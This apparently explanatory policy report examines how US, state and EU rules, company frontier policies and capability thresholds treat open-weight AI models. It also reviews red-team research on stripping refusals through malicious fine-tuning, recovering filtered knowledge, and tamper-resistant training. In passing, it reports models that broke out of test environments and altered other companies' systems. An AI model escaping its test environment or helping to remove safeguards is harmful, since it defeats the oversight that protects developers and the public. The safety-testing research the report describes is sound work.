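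In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would have covered only the most advanced models and overridden state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as makers of such models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

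Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it "a full-on licensing regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet* and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the Act might also extend that practice to open-weight models, which the administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out. A law that required approval for every release would cover them unless it made an exception.

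A draft bill circulated by Anthropic treats security and release very differently. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, praises its provisions on companies' security but objects that it would make dangerous models very hard to block. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

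Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted by Hashim, notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model unblocked. If the court wrongly declined to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, a later order could not undo the release. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

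Anthropic had already faced criticism from the other side in July, when NVIDIA organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed some days after the letter appeared, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. The company said it did not support a ban on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), of the technology site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic only wanted to ban everything that makes them good. Open-source developers had made the same complaint about SB 1047, that a rule can explicitly permit open weights and still attach conditions that no open-weight developer can meet.

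### The SAFE AI Act draft

Critics similarly say that the newest House proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act), would require developers to get federal permission before publishing open weights. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. They have not yet introduced the bill.

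*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency and civil penalties. Jacobs adds a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". As the sponsors describe it, the plan is milder than requiring permission before release, because an emergency power normally leaves developers free to release a model unless the government acts.

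But the announcement doesn't mention open weights, so it doesn't answer the critics directly, and one of its statements could support them. Maloy says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill brings in outsiders to check the work. If a developer may publish whatever the outsiders conclude, this is a disclosure rule. But if an unfavourable conclusion stops the release, the developer in effect needs the outsiders' permission, even if no official issues a licence.

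Hashim and colleagues also only partly support the critics. They rank the SAFE draft and MONITOR as the strongest bills so far, and write that both bills and a revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models. But when they compare the bills, they single out MONITOR as requiring approval before release. The critics' claim is therefore accurate for MONITOR but unproven for the SAFE draft.

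The critics have a better argument based on the sponsors' promise that the act would be "a floor – not a ceiling". States could pass stricter laws, and none of the three federal bills would now override them, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. A company can fairly easily keep a hosted service out of one state, but it can't keep openly published weights out of California, because anyone who downloads them elsewhere can pass them on. A single large state with a strict rule on release could therefore determine what American developers publish anywhere, whatever Congress had intended.

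These proposals also bear on the prediction that security duties will lead to a ban on publishing. California's legislation moved the other way, as the broad duties in SB 1047 gave way to a narrower clause that expressly excludes published weights. Federal proposals have since grown stricter, but their sponsors cite other events as the reason. Jacobs refers to companies' models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer to recent AI incidents. In the best-known of these incidents, developers were testing their own closed models, whose weights had not been stolen. If Congress restricts open release in the next year or two, alarm about what models can do is a more likely cause than a precedent set by weight-security law.

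### Company policies that link ability to security

Several large developers have adopted voluntary policies that have much the same effect as the consistency argument. These policies set capability thresholds, which are tested levels of dangerous ability. Above a threshold, the developer has extra duties, including protecting the model's weights to a certain standard. Publishing those weights would then break the policy, unless the policy makes an exception for publication.

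Google DeepMind's policy ties dangerous abilities to RAND's security levels. In 2025 the company explained that anyone who obtained a model's weights might be able to remove the safeguards and use those abilities. That reasoning applies equally to thieves and to people who download published weights. Google can follow the policy and still release open weights because its open models, called Gemma, are weaker than the Gemini models it sells.

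The reason for a security threshold affects how long it should limit publication. Google DeepMind reserved its strictest security recommendations for models that could automate AI research. A company might guard such a model mainly because a rival could use it to catch up. That reason for withholding the weights would end once the company lost its lead, whereas a model's ability to help someone make biological weapons could remain a reason for decades.

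Anthropic applied a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so the standard has not prevented it from releasing one. But the same rule would have prohibited a company from publishing the weights of a model with the same abilities.

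OpenAI has had to apply its policy to both closed and open-weight models. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards and security controls for any model that reached "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology and released it with extra protections. Less than three weeks later it published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, after concluding that even a maliciously fine-tuned version did not reach High. Releasing an open-weight model above that threshold would have removed the protections on which the policy relied.

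Meta made the link between security and release most openly, although it was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta assessed how much a model would contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and used that assessment to decide both how closely to guard the model and whether to release it. If a model would significantly help someone carry out such a scenario, Meta would limit access to a research team and not release the model until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable the scenario, Meta would stop development and protect what it had already built against theft.

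Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow whatever framework they have published. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give SL3 protection to every model above a biological threshold, with no exception for open release. If it then released the weights of such a model, it could be breaking California law, even though SB 53's security clause covers only unreleased weights. The company could amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

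A company that wants to keep the option of publishing its models' weights could write two separate promises. The first would be to protect dangerous weights while they are secret. The second would state which tests a version of the model without safeguards must pass before the company publishes the model. The security promise would then not limit release by accident, and outsiders could see how much danger the company would accept in a published model.

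## Ways of exempting weaker models

Most AI models are too weak to be worth guarding or keeping off the internet, so a sensible rule leaves them alone. The difficulty is deciding which models count as weak. Governments have used or considered five designs:

- A fixed compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^26.
- A developer-size threshold covers companies above a set level of revenue or spending.
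- A best-open-model exemption leaves out any model weaker than the strongest one already published.
- A capability threshold covers models that show a set level of dangerous ability in tests.
- A blanket exemption leaves out every open-weight model, however strong.

### Compute and company size as stand-ins

A developer can calculate a model's training computation in advance, so it can know before training starts whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a worse one as methods improve. Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for Kimi K3. With a similar gain, a developer could use 4 × 10^25 operations to build a model that would once have needed 10^26, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not apply to it.

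DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model was quite capable for the amount of computation used to train it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites a test of offensive hacking knowledge on which R1 scored over 90%. R1's base model used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight in use for every token, so the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of 10^26. R1's later training added much less. The test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't prove that R1 could carry out an attack, but under a threshold of 10^26 operations, nobody would have had a reason to check. De Gregorio also warns that a rigid threshold can catch inefficient models that are harmless.

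A size threshold is meant to protect small firms from requirements such as outside audits, which are a much heavier burden for a firm with $5 million in revenue than for one with $5 billion. But a small firm can distill or fine-tune a capable model cheaply, and a new company can train a frontier model on investors' money before it earns anything. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. They therefore exempt low-revenue developers however much compute they use, and high-revenue developers whose capable models fall below the compute threshold.

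### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on exporting advanced chips and model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that it did not control weights freely available to the public.

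The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary. If the most advanced published model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have been exempt, although it was above the original threshold of 10^26. The department reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. At first this exemption made no difference, because the largest well-documented open model, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below the original threshold.

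Commerce meant to exempt weaker models, but it measured strength by the computation used in training. The closed model in this example could be exempt even if better methods made it stronger than the published one, while inefficient training with 5 × 10^26 operations could produce a weaker closed model that still needed a licence. Companies could classify their own models, with the help of BIS guidance and technical opinions from two other government bodies, or ask BIS to do it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested that its clients might dread doing it themselves.

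For models above the line, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) combined export control with weight security. Companies based in listed countries could receive controlled weights in many places abroad without a licence if they kept them in a sufficiently secure facility. The facility had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights. An interface fast enough to let the weights out within six months could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a one-terabyte model, this would apply to any interface faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

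The guidelines for these facilities end with a clause that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them publicly. This makes more sense if the aim was to stop a rival from getting something nobody else had than if it was to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Commerce also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

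The exemption was never tested in practice. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet its security conditions. In May 2025, two days before the 120 days ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

### The security commitment in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI has a similar exemption, but it compares models by capability instead of computation. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its sixth commitment on safety and security commits signatories to protecting their most advanced models well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose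 weights the public can download. For any other model, the duty ends when the developer securely deletes the weights or when they become available for download.

This wording is clearer than that of the American state laws, which protect "unreleased" weights and leave some doubt about whether they cover closed models already on sale. Under the Code, the duty continues while a developer sells access to a model and ends when the weights are published, so the security commitment gives the developer no reason to keep them private. The commitment also doesn't require the developer to protect the official download page from tampering after that.

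The commitment does not specify how to decide whether one model is inferior to another, and the answer may depend on which abilities count. When the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. A signatory in Anthropic's position could have cited that score to argue that the Code no longer required it to secure Fable 5's weights. But open models were still months behind in hacking in October, so Fable 5 may well have remained the more dangerous model to steal.

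A safer version of the exemption would compare closed and open models on each dangerous ability separately, with their safeguards removed. A closed model would be exempt only if a single open model was at least as good on every one of these abilities. This would take more testing, but it would stop a developer from citing an open model's skill at office work to exempt a closed model that is better at hacking.

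The Code's exemption also does not require the stronger model's owner to have consented to its release. If thieves stole a strong closed model and posted its weights online, signatories would no longer have to secure weaker models. This fits the exemption's reasoning, because other thieves could download the stronger model instead, but it means that one company's poor security can release other companies from this duty.

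### Strong open models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models trained with fewer operations. The developer of any model in this category, open or closed, must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

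De Gregorio worries about how regulators will define "free and open-source". A strict definition would require developers to release their training data, which most open-weight developers don't do. De Gregorio says these developers would then face all the systemic-risk duties, while a loose definition would let dangerous models escape scrutiny. Both fears seem overstated for the strongest models, because models with systemic risk don't get the exemption under either definition. The licence therefore mainly affects how much paperwork the developers of weaker models have to do.

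The Code's exemption from security requirements also leaves its other commitments in place. A signatory must still give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and must decide whether to proceed based on whether the risks are acceptable. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code treats open models as hard to monitor after release, and puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model. They also cite reports that Mistral, France's best-known open-weight developer, had committed to the Code.

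The exemption may not protect a company from the AI Act itself, which separately requires developers to secure models with systemic risk. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Developers may also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but a company that did so could not simply rely on the Code's exemption. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin a year later.

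The chairs who drafted the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they explained that the core of the systemic-risk definition is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. As computation gets cheaper, more models will pass the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, including some that are far behind the frontier. But the standard in the definition rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model can stop meeting it without becoming any less dangerous.

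### Testing for dangerous ability

A capability threshold avoids these problems by measuring what lawmakers are worried about. De Gregorio favours controls on specific high-risk abilities, such as reliably writing working exploits for critical software flaws, over restrictions on whole models. Özcan and colleagues similarly want a developer's freedom to publish to depend on demonstrated safety. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, which makes it hard to justify treating all open models alike.

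Exempting models based on test results requires reliable tests. Even if testers remove a model's refusals and it doesn't recognise the test, they can underestimate it by chance. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack in only one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a regulator who stopped there could wrongly conclude that it was incapable of the attack. With 30 attempts, the chance of no success falls to about 4%.

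There is also no agreed threshold below which a model counts as safe to release. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with very little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their example is Meta, which published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. A law exempting weaker models would need to specify the tests and who runs them, or each developer would in effect set its own threshold.

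Nobody can run expensive tests on all of the hundreds of thousands of models available for download, so a government also needs a cheap way to choose which ones to test. Choosing by compute or company size would bring back the gaps that testing was supposed to close. The government could add other criteria, such as training on specialised biological data or distillation from a model that already exceeds the capability threshold. These criteria would rely on developers to disclose how they trained their models, but they would cover some small models that a compute threshold misses.

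### The White House's exemption for open models

In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly left open-weight models out of its review of frontier models altogether. An executive order in early June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their models for cybersecurity tests, and officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy who said that open models were exempt.

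The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay before release. It could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes, but it also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. But removing the exemption might not bring those models in. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which Washington can't expect from developers in adversarial nations. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

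MacCarthy objects that the government should choose which models to review by their risk, not by how developers release them. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously than 1.1. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give the government something to bargain with in talks with China.

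MacCarthy is right about pre-release review. Nobody can recall an open model, so open release is, if anything, a reason to examine a model more carefully. A capability threshold would already exempt open models that are too weak to be dangerous, so a blanket exemption is unnecessary even if open models are behind the frontier, as its supporters can argue. A blanket exemption would also let any dangerous open model skip the review, though such a model needs it most.

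Officials seem to have had doubts from the start about leaving out open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to add open models with frontier-level capabilities. A White House official set that level at Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report.

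Part of the reason was commercial: if only closed models can pass a government review, businesses may hesitate to use an open model without that approval, even if it is cheaper. Some officials feared that the exemption would discourage American companies from developing open models, though they also recognised that tests lasting up to 30 days could slow the technology down. Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Letting developers voluntarily submit open models for review might address the commercial concern without delaying anyone else, but it would do little about dangerous open models.

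The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it has made the change or whether the level would stay where it is. If officials keep the level at the ability of GPT-5.6, more open models will reach it as they improve. If "frontier" means the best closed models of the day, an open model that is always a few months behind will never reach that level, however dangerous the model becomes.

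### Five invented models under the five designs

Suppose a law requires developers to guard a model's weights until publication and to let outside experts test the model before release. The designs compared here differ only in which models the law covers. Suppose also that today's best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train and is below the danger line. A model crosses that line if it gives significant help in making a biological weapon once its refusals are removed. The five models below are invented, and each is assessed as if the other four did not exist.

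| Model | Training operations | Developer's yearly revenue | Overall ability | Danger line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open model | 10^24 | $5 million | Far below the best open model | Below |
| Large but ordinary open model | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Slightly below the best open model | Below |
| Closed model weaker than the best open one | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Slightly below the best open model | Below |
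| Small distilled model with dangerous skills, meant for open release | 10^24 | $5 million | Far below the best open model | Above |
| First leading open model to cross the danger line | 5 × 10^26 | $200 million | Above the best open model | Above |

The next table uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a size threshold of $500 million in revenue. The best-open-model exemption compares models by overall ability, and the blanket exemption applies to no closed models. "Needless" marks a harmless model that the law covers, and "missed" marks a dangerous one that it exempts.

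| Model | Compute threshold | Size threshold | Best-open-model exemption | Capability threshold | Blanket exemption for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak open model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Large but ordinary open model | Covered (needless) | Covered (needless) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Closed model weaker than the best open one | Covered (needless) | Covered (needless) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered (needless) |
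| Small distilled model with dangerous skills | Exempt (missed) | Exempt (missed) | Exempt (missed) | Covered | Exempt (missed) |
| First leading open model to cross the danger line | Covered | Exempt (missed) | Covered | Covered | Exempt (missed) |

The size threshold does worst, since it covers two harmless models and misses both dangerous ones. This result depends partly on the invented revenues. The threshold would cover the developer of the leading open model if it earned $600 million a year, but an open-weight developer may well earn little.

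Four of the five designs would exempt the small distilled model from the security requirements. A compute threshold would exempt it because its own training took little compute, although training the larger model it learned from may have taken hundreds of times as many operations. A law could count the larger model's training as well, but it would then also cover many harmless models that learned from large ones. The best-open-model exemption would apply to the small model because its overall ability is low. If that exemption compared models on biological ability alone, the small model would remain subject to the requirements.

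A capability threshold classifies all five models correctly, but only because the example assumes that someone tests them properly. Before testing, nobody knows that the large open model is ordinary or that the small one is dangerous, so covering the large model may be a reasonable precaution. Only tests can show that covering it is needless. If the government used a compute threshold to decide which models to test, it would test three of the five and miss the small distilled one.

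The blanket exemption works well only while every open model is harmless. The White House framework avoids one of the blanket exemption's errors, because it covers only state-of-the-art closed models and so would probably exclude the weaker closed model in the table. It would still exempt both dangerous open models.

### When the best open model keeps getting better

The best-open-model exemption does fairly well in the table, but the table shows a single moment. The exemption's threshold rises whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model. European officials had no say in whether Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, but once its weights became available in July 2026, signatories of the Code no longer had to secure any model inferior to it. If a leading open model crossed the danger line, the exemption would also cover dangerous closed models weaker than it.

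The argument for this rise is that security requirements should depend only on marginal risk, meaning the risk that theft adds beyond what open models already allow. Suppose the best open model scores 40 for some dangerous ability. A thief who steals a closed model that scores 45 gains 5 points, but a thief who steals one that scores 35 gains nothing. If someone then releases an open model that scores 50, stealing the 45-point model gains nothing either, so making its developer keep paying for security would not keep the ability from anyone.

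This is a good argument if the thief can use the open model instead. A small criminal group may not be able to get the 64 accelerators recommended for K3 without attracting attention. A closed model that scores 35 but runs on a laptop could be more useful to such a group than an open one that scores 40, so securing the closed model would still prevent some harm. An exemption could allow for this by comparing a closed model only with open models that need similar hardware.

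The objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than 3 points above the best open one. If the best open model starts at 40, the next four releases can score 43, 46, 49 and 52. The fourth passes the threshold, although no release added more than 3 points. Two competitors could do this by taking turns, and each could truthfully say that its release made little difference.

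Exempting only models that are strictly weaker than the best open one doesn't prevent this if the only duty is to keep weights secure. The developer of a 43-point model has to guard it at first, but may then publish it, which ends the duty and raises the line for everyone else. The line almost never comes back down, because people keep their copies. (Under the Code's wording it might fall if a model disappeared from every public website, but criminals who had already downloaded it would keep the ability.)

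Small steps do have one advantage over a single large one, because each release gives defenders time to see what people do with the new model and fix weaknesses before a stronger one arrives. This helps much more against hacking than against biological weapons.

The marginal-risk argument is stronger for security than for publication. Publishing a stronger model raises the baseline for judging the next release, because everyone can download it, while a theft leaves that baseline unchanged if the thief keeps the weights private. A government can therefore reasonably use a best-open-model exemption to decide which closed models need expensive protection, without treating it as permission to publish models only slightly stronger than the last release.

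To stop small increases in dangerous ability from adding up across releases, a government could compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, or set an absolute ceiling on dangerous ability. Either rule would slow the increase only among developers who obey it. If a foreign company had already published a 52-point model, an American developer with a 51-point model would have to hold it back, and criminals would download the foreign one. The ceiling would help most before anyone had crossed it, when it could still delay the first dangerous release.

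## Whether a model above the threshold can be published safely

A capability threshold bans the open release of models above it unless developers can build highly capable models that still pass a safety test after hostile users have modified them. If such models can be built, the threshold is a condition that careful developers can meet.

Whether a model above the threshold can be published safely depends partly on what the threshold measures. A model above a threshold for general ability or computation could still be safe to publish, because it may be excellent at law and programming but of little use for making a pathogen. If the threshold measures dangerous ability after modification, any model above it is already known to be unsafe to publish. Developers need to know whether a model can be strong in general and stay weak at a few dangerous tasks, even when someone with the weights tries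 to teach it those tasks.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers have often tested open-weight models by counting how many harmful requests the models refuse, but this is little help in judging a model whose refusals someone has removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, but a safety test has to account for the few who have both.

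*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make a dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b before the company published it. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker using OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

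The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

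In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. It did better than human experts on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

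The hacking version scored below o3 on every test where the two differed. In simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints from the testers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

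OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two findings that informed the decision to publish. The company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model stayed below High in both fields even after this fine-tuning. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

gpt-oss passed because it was not capable enough to be dangerous, not because its safeguards held. Fine-tuning removed its refusals. OpenAI had also filtered the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. The case therefore shows that a developer can test the worst case and publish a model that is behind the frontier, but it is not an example of a frontier model passing.

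Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably understated what those models already made possible and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But their training data were limited, and they did not try adding the filtered documents back, so a determined attacker might have drawn more capability from gpt-oss than they did.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, without external oversight. SecureBio's tests provided some outside scrutiny, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The objection applies more strongly to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

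### Tests of open models in 2026

The government tests of leading open-weight models in 2026 were less demanding. AISI measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without any special effort to draw out their full ability, and says its results are probably slight underestimates. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only selected hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests. K3 scored 32% on the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Neither government report covers biology or describes malicious fine-tuning, so the results are a lower limit on what a hostile user could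 do with the published weights.

K3 also seems to lack some of the weaknesses that made gpt-oss fairly harmless. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Irregular reports that K3 kept track of long attacks, recovered from failed approaches and was more reliable than GLM-5.2. A developer testing a model like K3 therefore can't rely on such weaknesses to keep it safe.

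Outsiders could examine an open model much as SecureBio, a nonprofit, recently tested a closed one. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's tests included a version without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused them all.

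That correction would do little for an open-weight model, because users could undo it. The version without safeguards would be the most important one to test, and the testers would need extra time to fine-tune it. Still, the example suggests that an outside test need not delay a release for months.

Even a thorough test leaves some doubt about whether a model is safe, and a threshold is much stricter if the developer must remove that doubt. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on reasonably confident evidence of unacceptable risk. Under that rule, a model with an uncertain test result could be published. If the developer had to prove that no attacker could make the model dangerous, probably no frontier model would pass, because testing can cover only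 some of the possible attacks.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could make its model more likely to be safe to publish by never teaching it the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A program searched the training documents for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It passed any document with at least two of these terms to a small AI model, which checked it for the kind of biology the researchers wanted to exclude. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

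The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of bioweapons-related knowledge, and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Researchers disagree about how much protection this offers in practice. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attacker who already has suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, but expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless substitute data they used, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers more than $200,000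 to make.

Both points can be true. If they are, filtering mainly hinders people who lack expertise and does little against a state with its own biologists. It could also fail suddenly if one person assembled a good dataset and posted it for everyone else.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but left them about as good with other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 at most. Such data are easier to get than expert instructions for making a weapon, so this is a hard case for filtering. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation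 Models* similarly warns that filtered biological models may retain harmful knowledge that common techniques can recover.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, for example from a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood every attack. Keyword filters also discard many harmless documents. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for some narrow topics or for simple tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

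The failure of OpenAI's filtering is only weak evidence against the method, because halving some datasets still leaves a model plenty to learn from. A bigger uncertainty is whether filtering works on much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and more capable models might learn the same skills from fewer of the documents left after filtering.

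### Training that resists later modification

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't otherwise make the subject harder to learn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to train a model so that the filtered subject would also be harder to learn later. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

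They compared this method with three others: filtering whole documents, filtering individual medical words, and RMU, which tries to remove knowledge after training. The table shows their results for a model with about one billion weights. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, and each figure is the change from a model trained on everything. A good method raises the loss for medicine and leaves the other losses nearly unchanged.

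| Method | Loss, general questions | Loss, biology | Loss, medicine | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Word filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

An attacker needed about 20 times as much medical text to undo DETER as to undo document filtering. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the attacker needed only three times as much, so DETER may work better in larger models. RMU looked strongest before the attack, but the attack undid it quickly.

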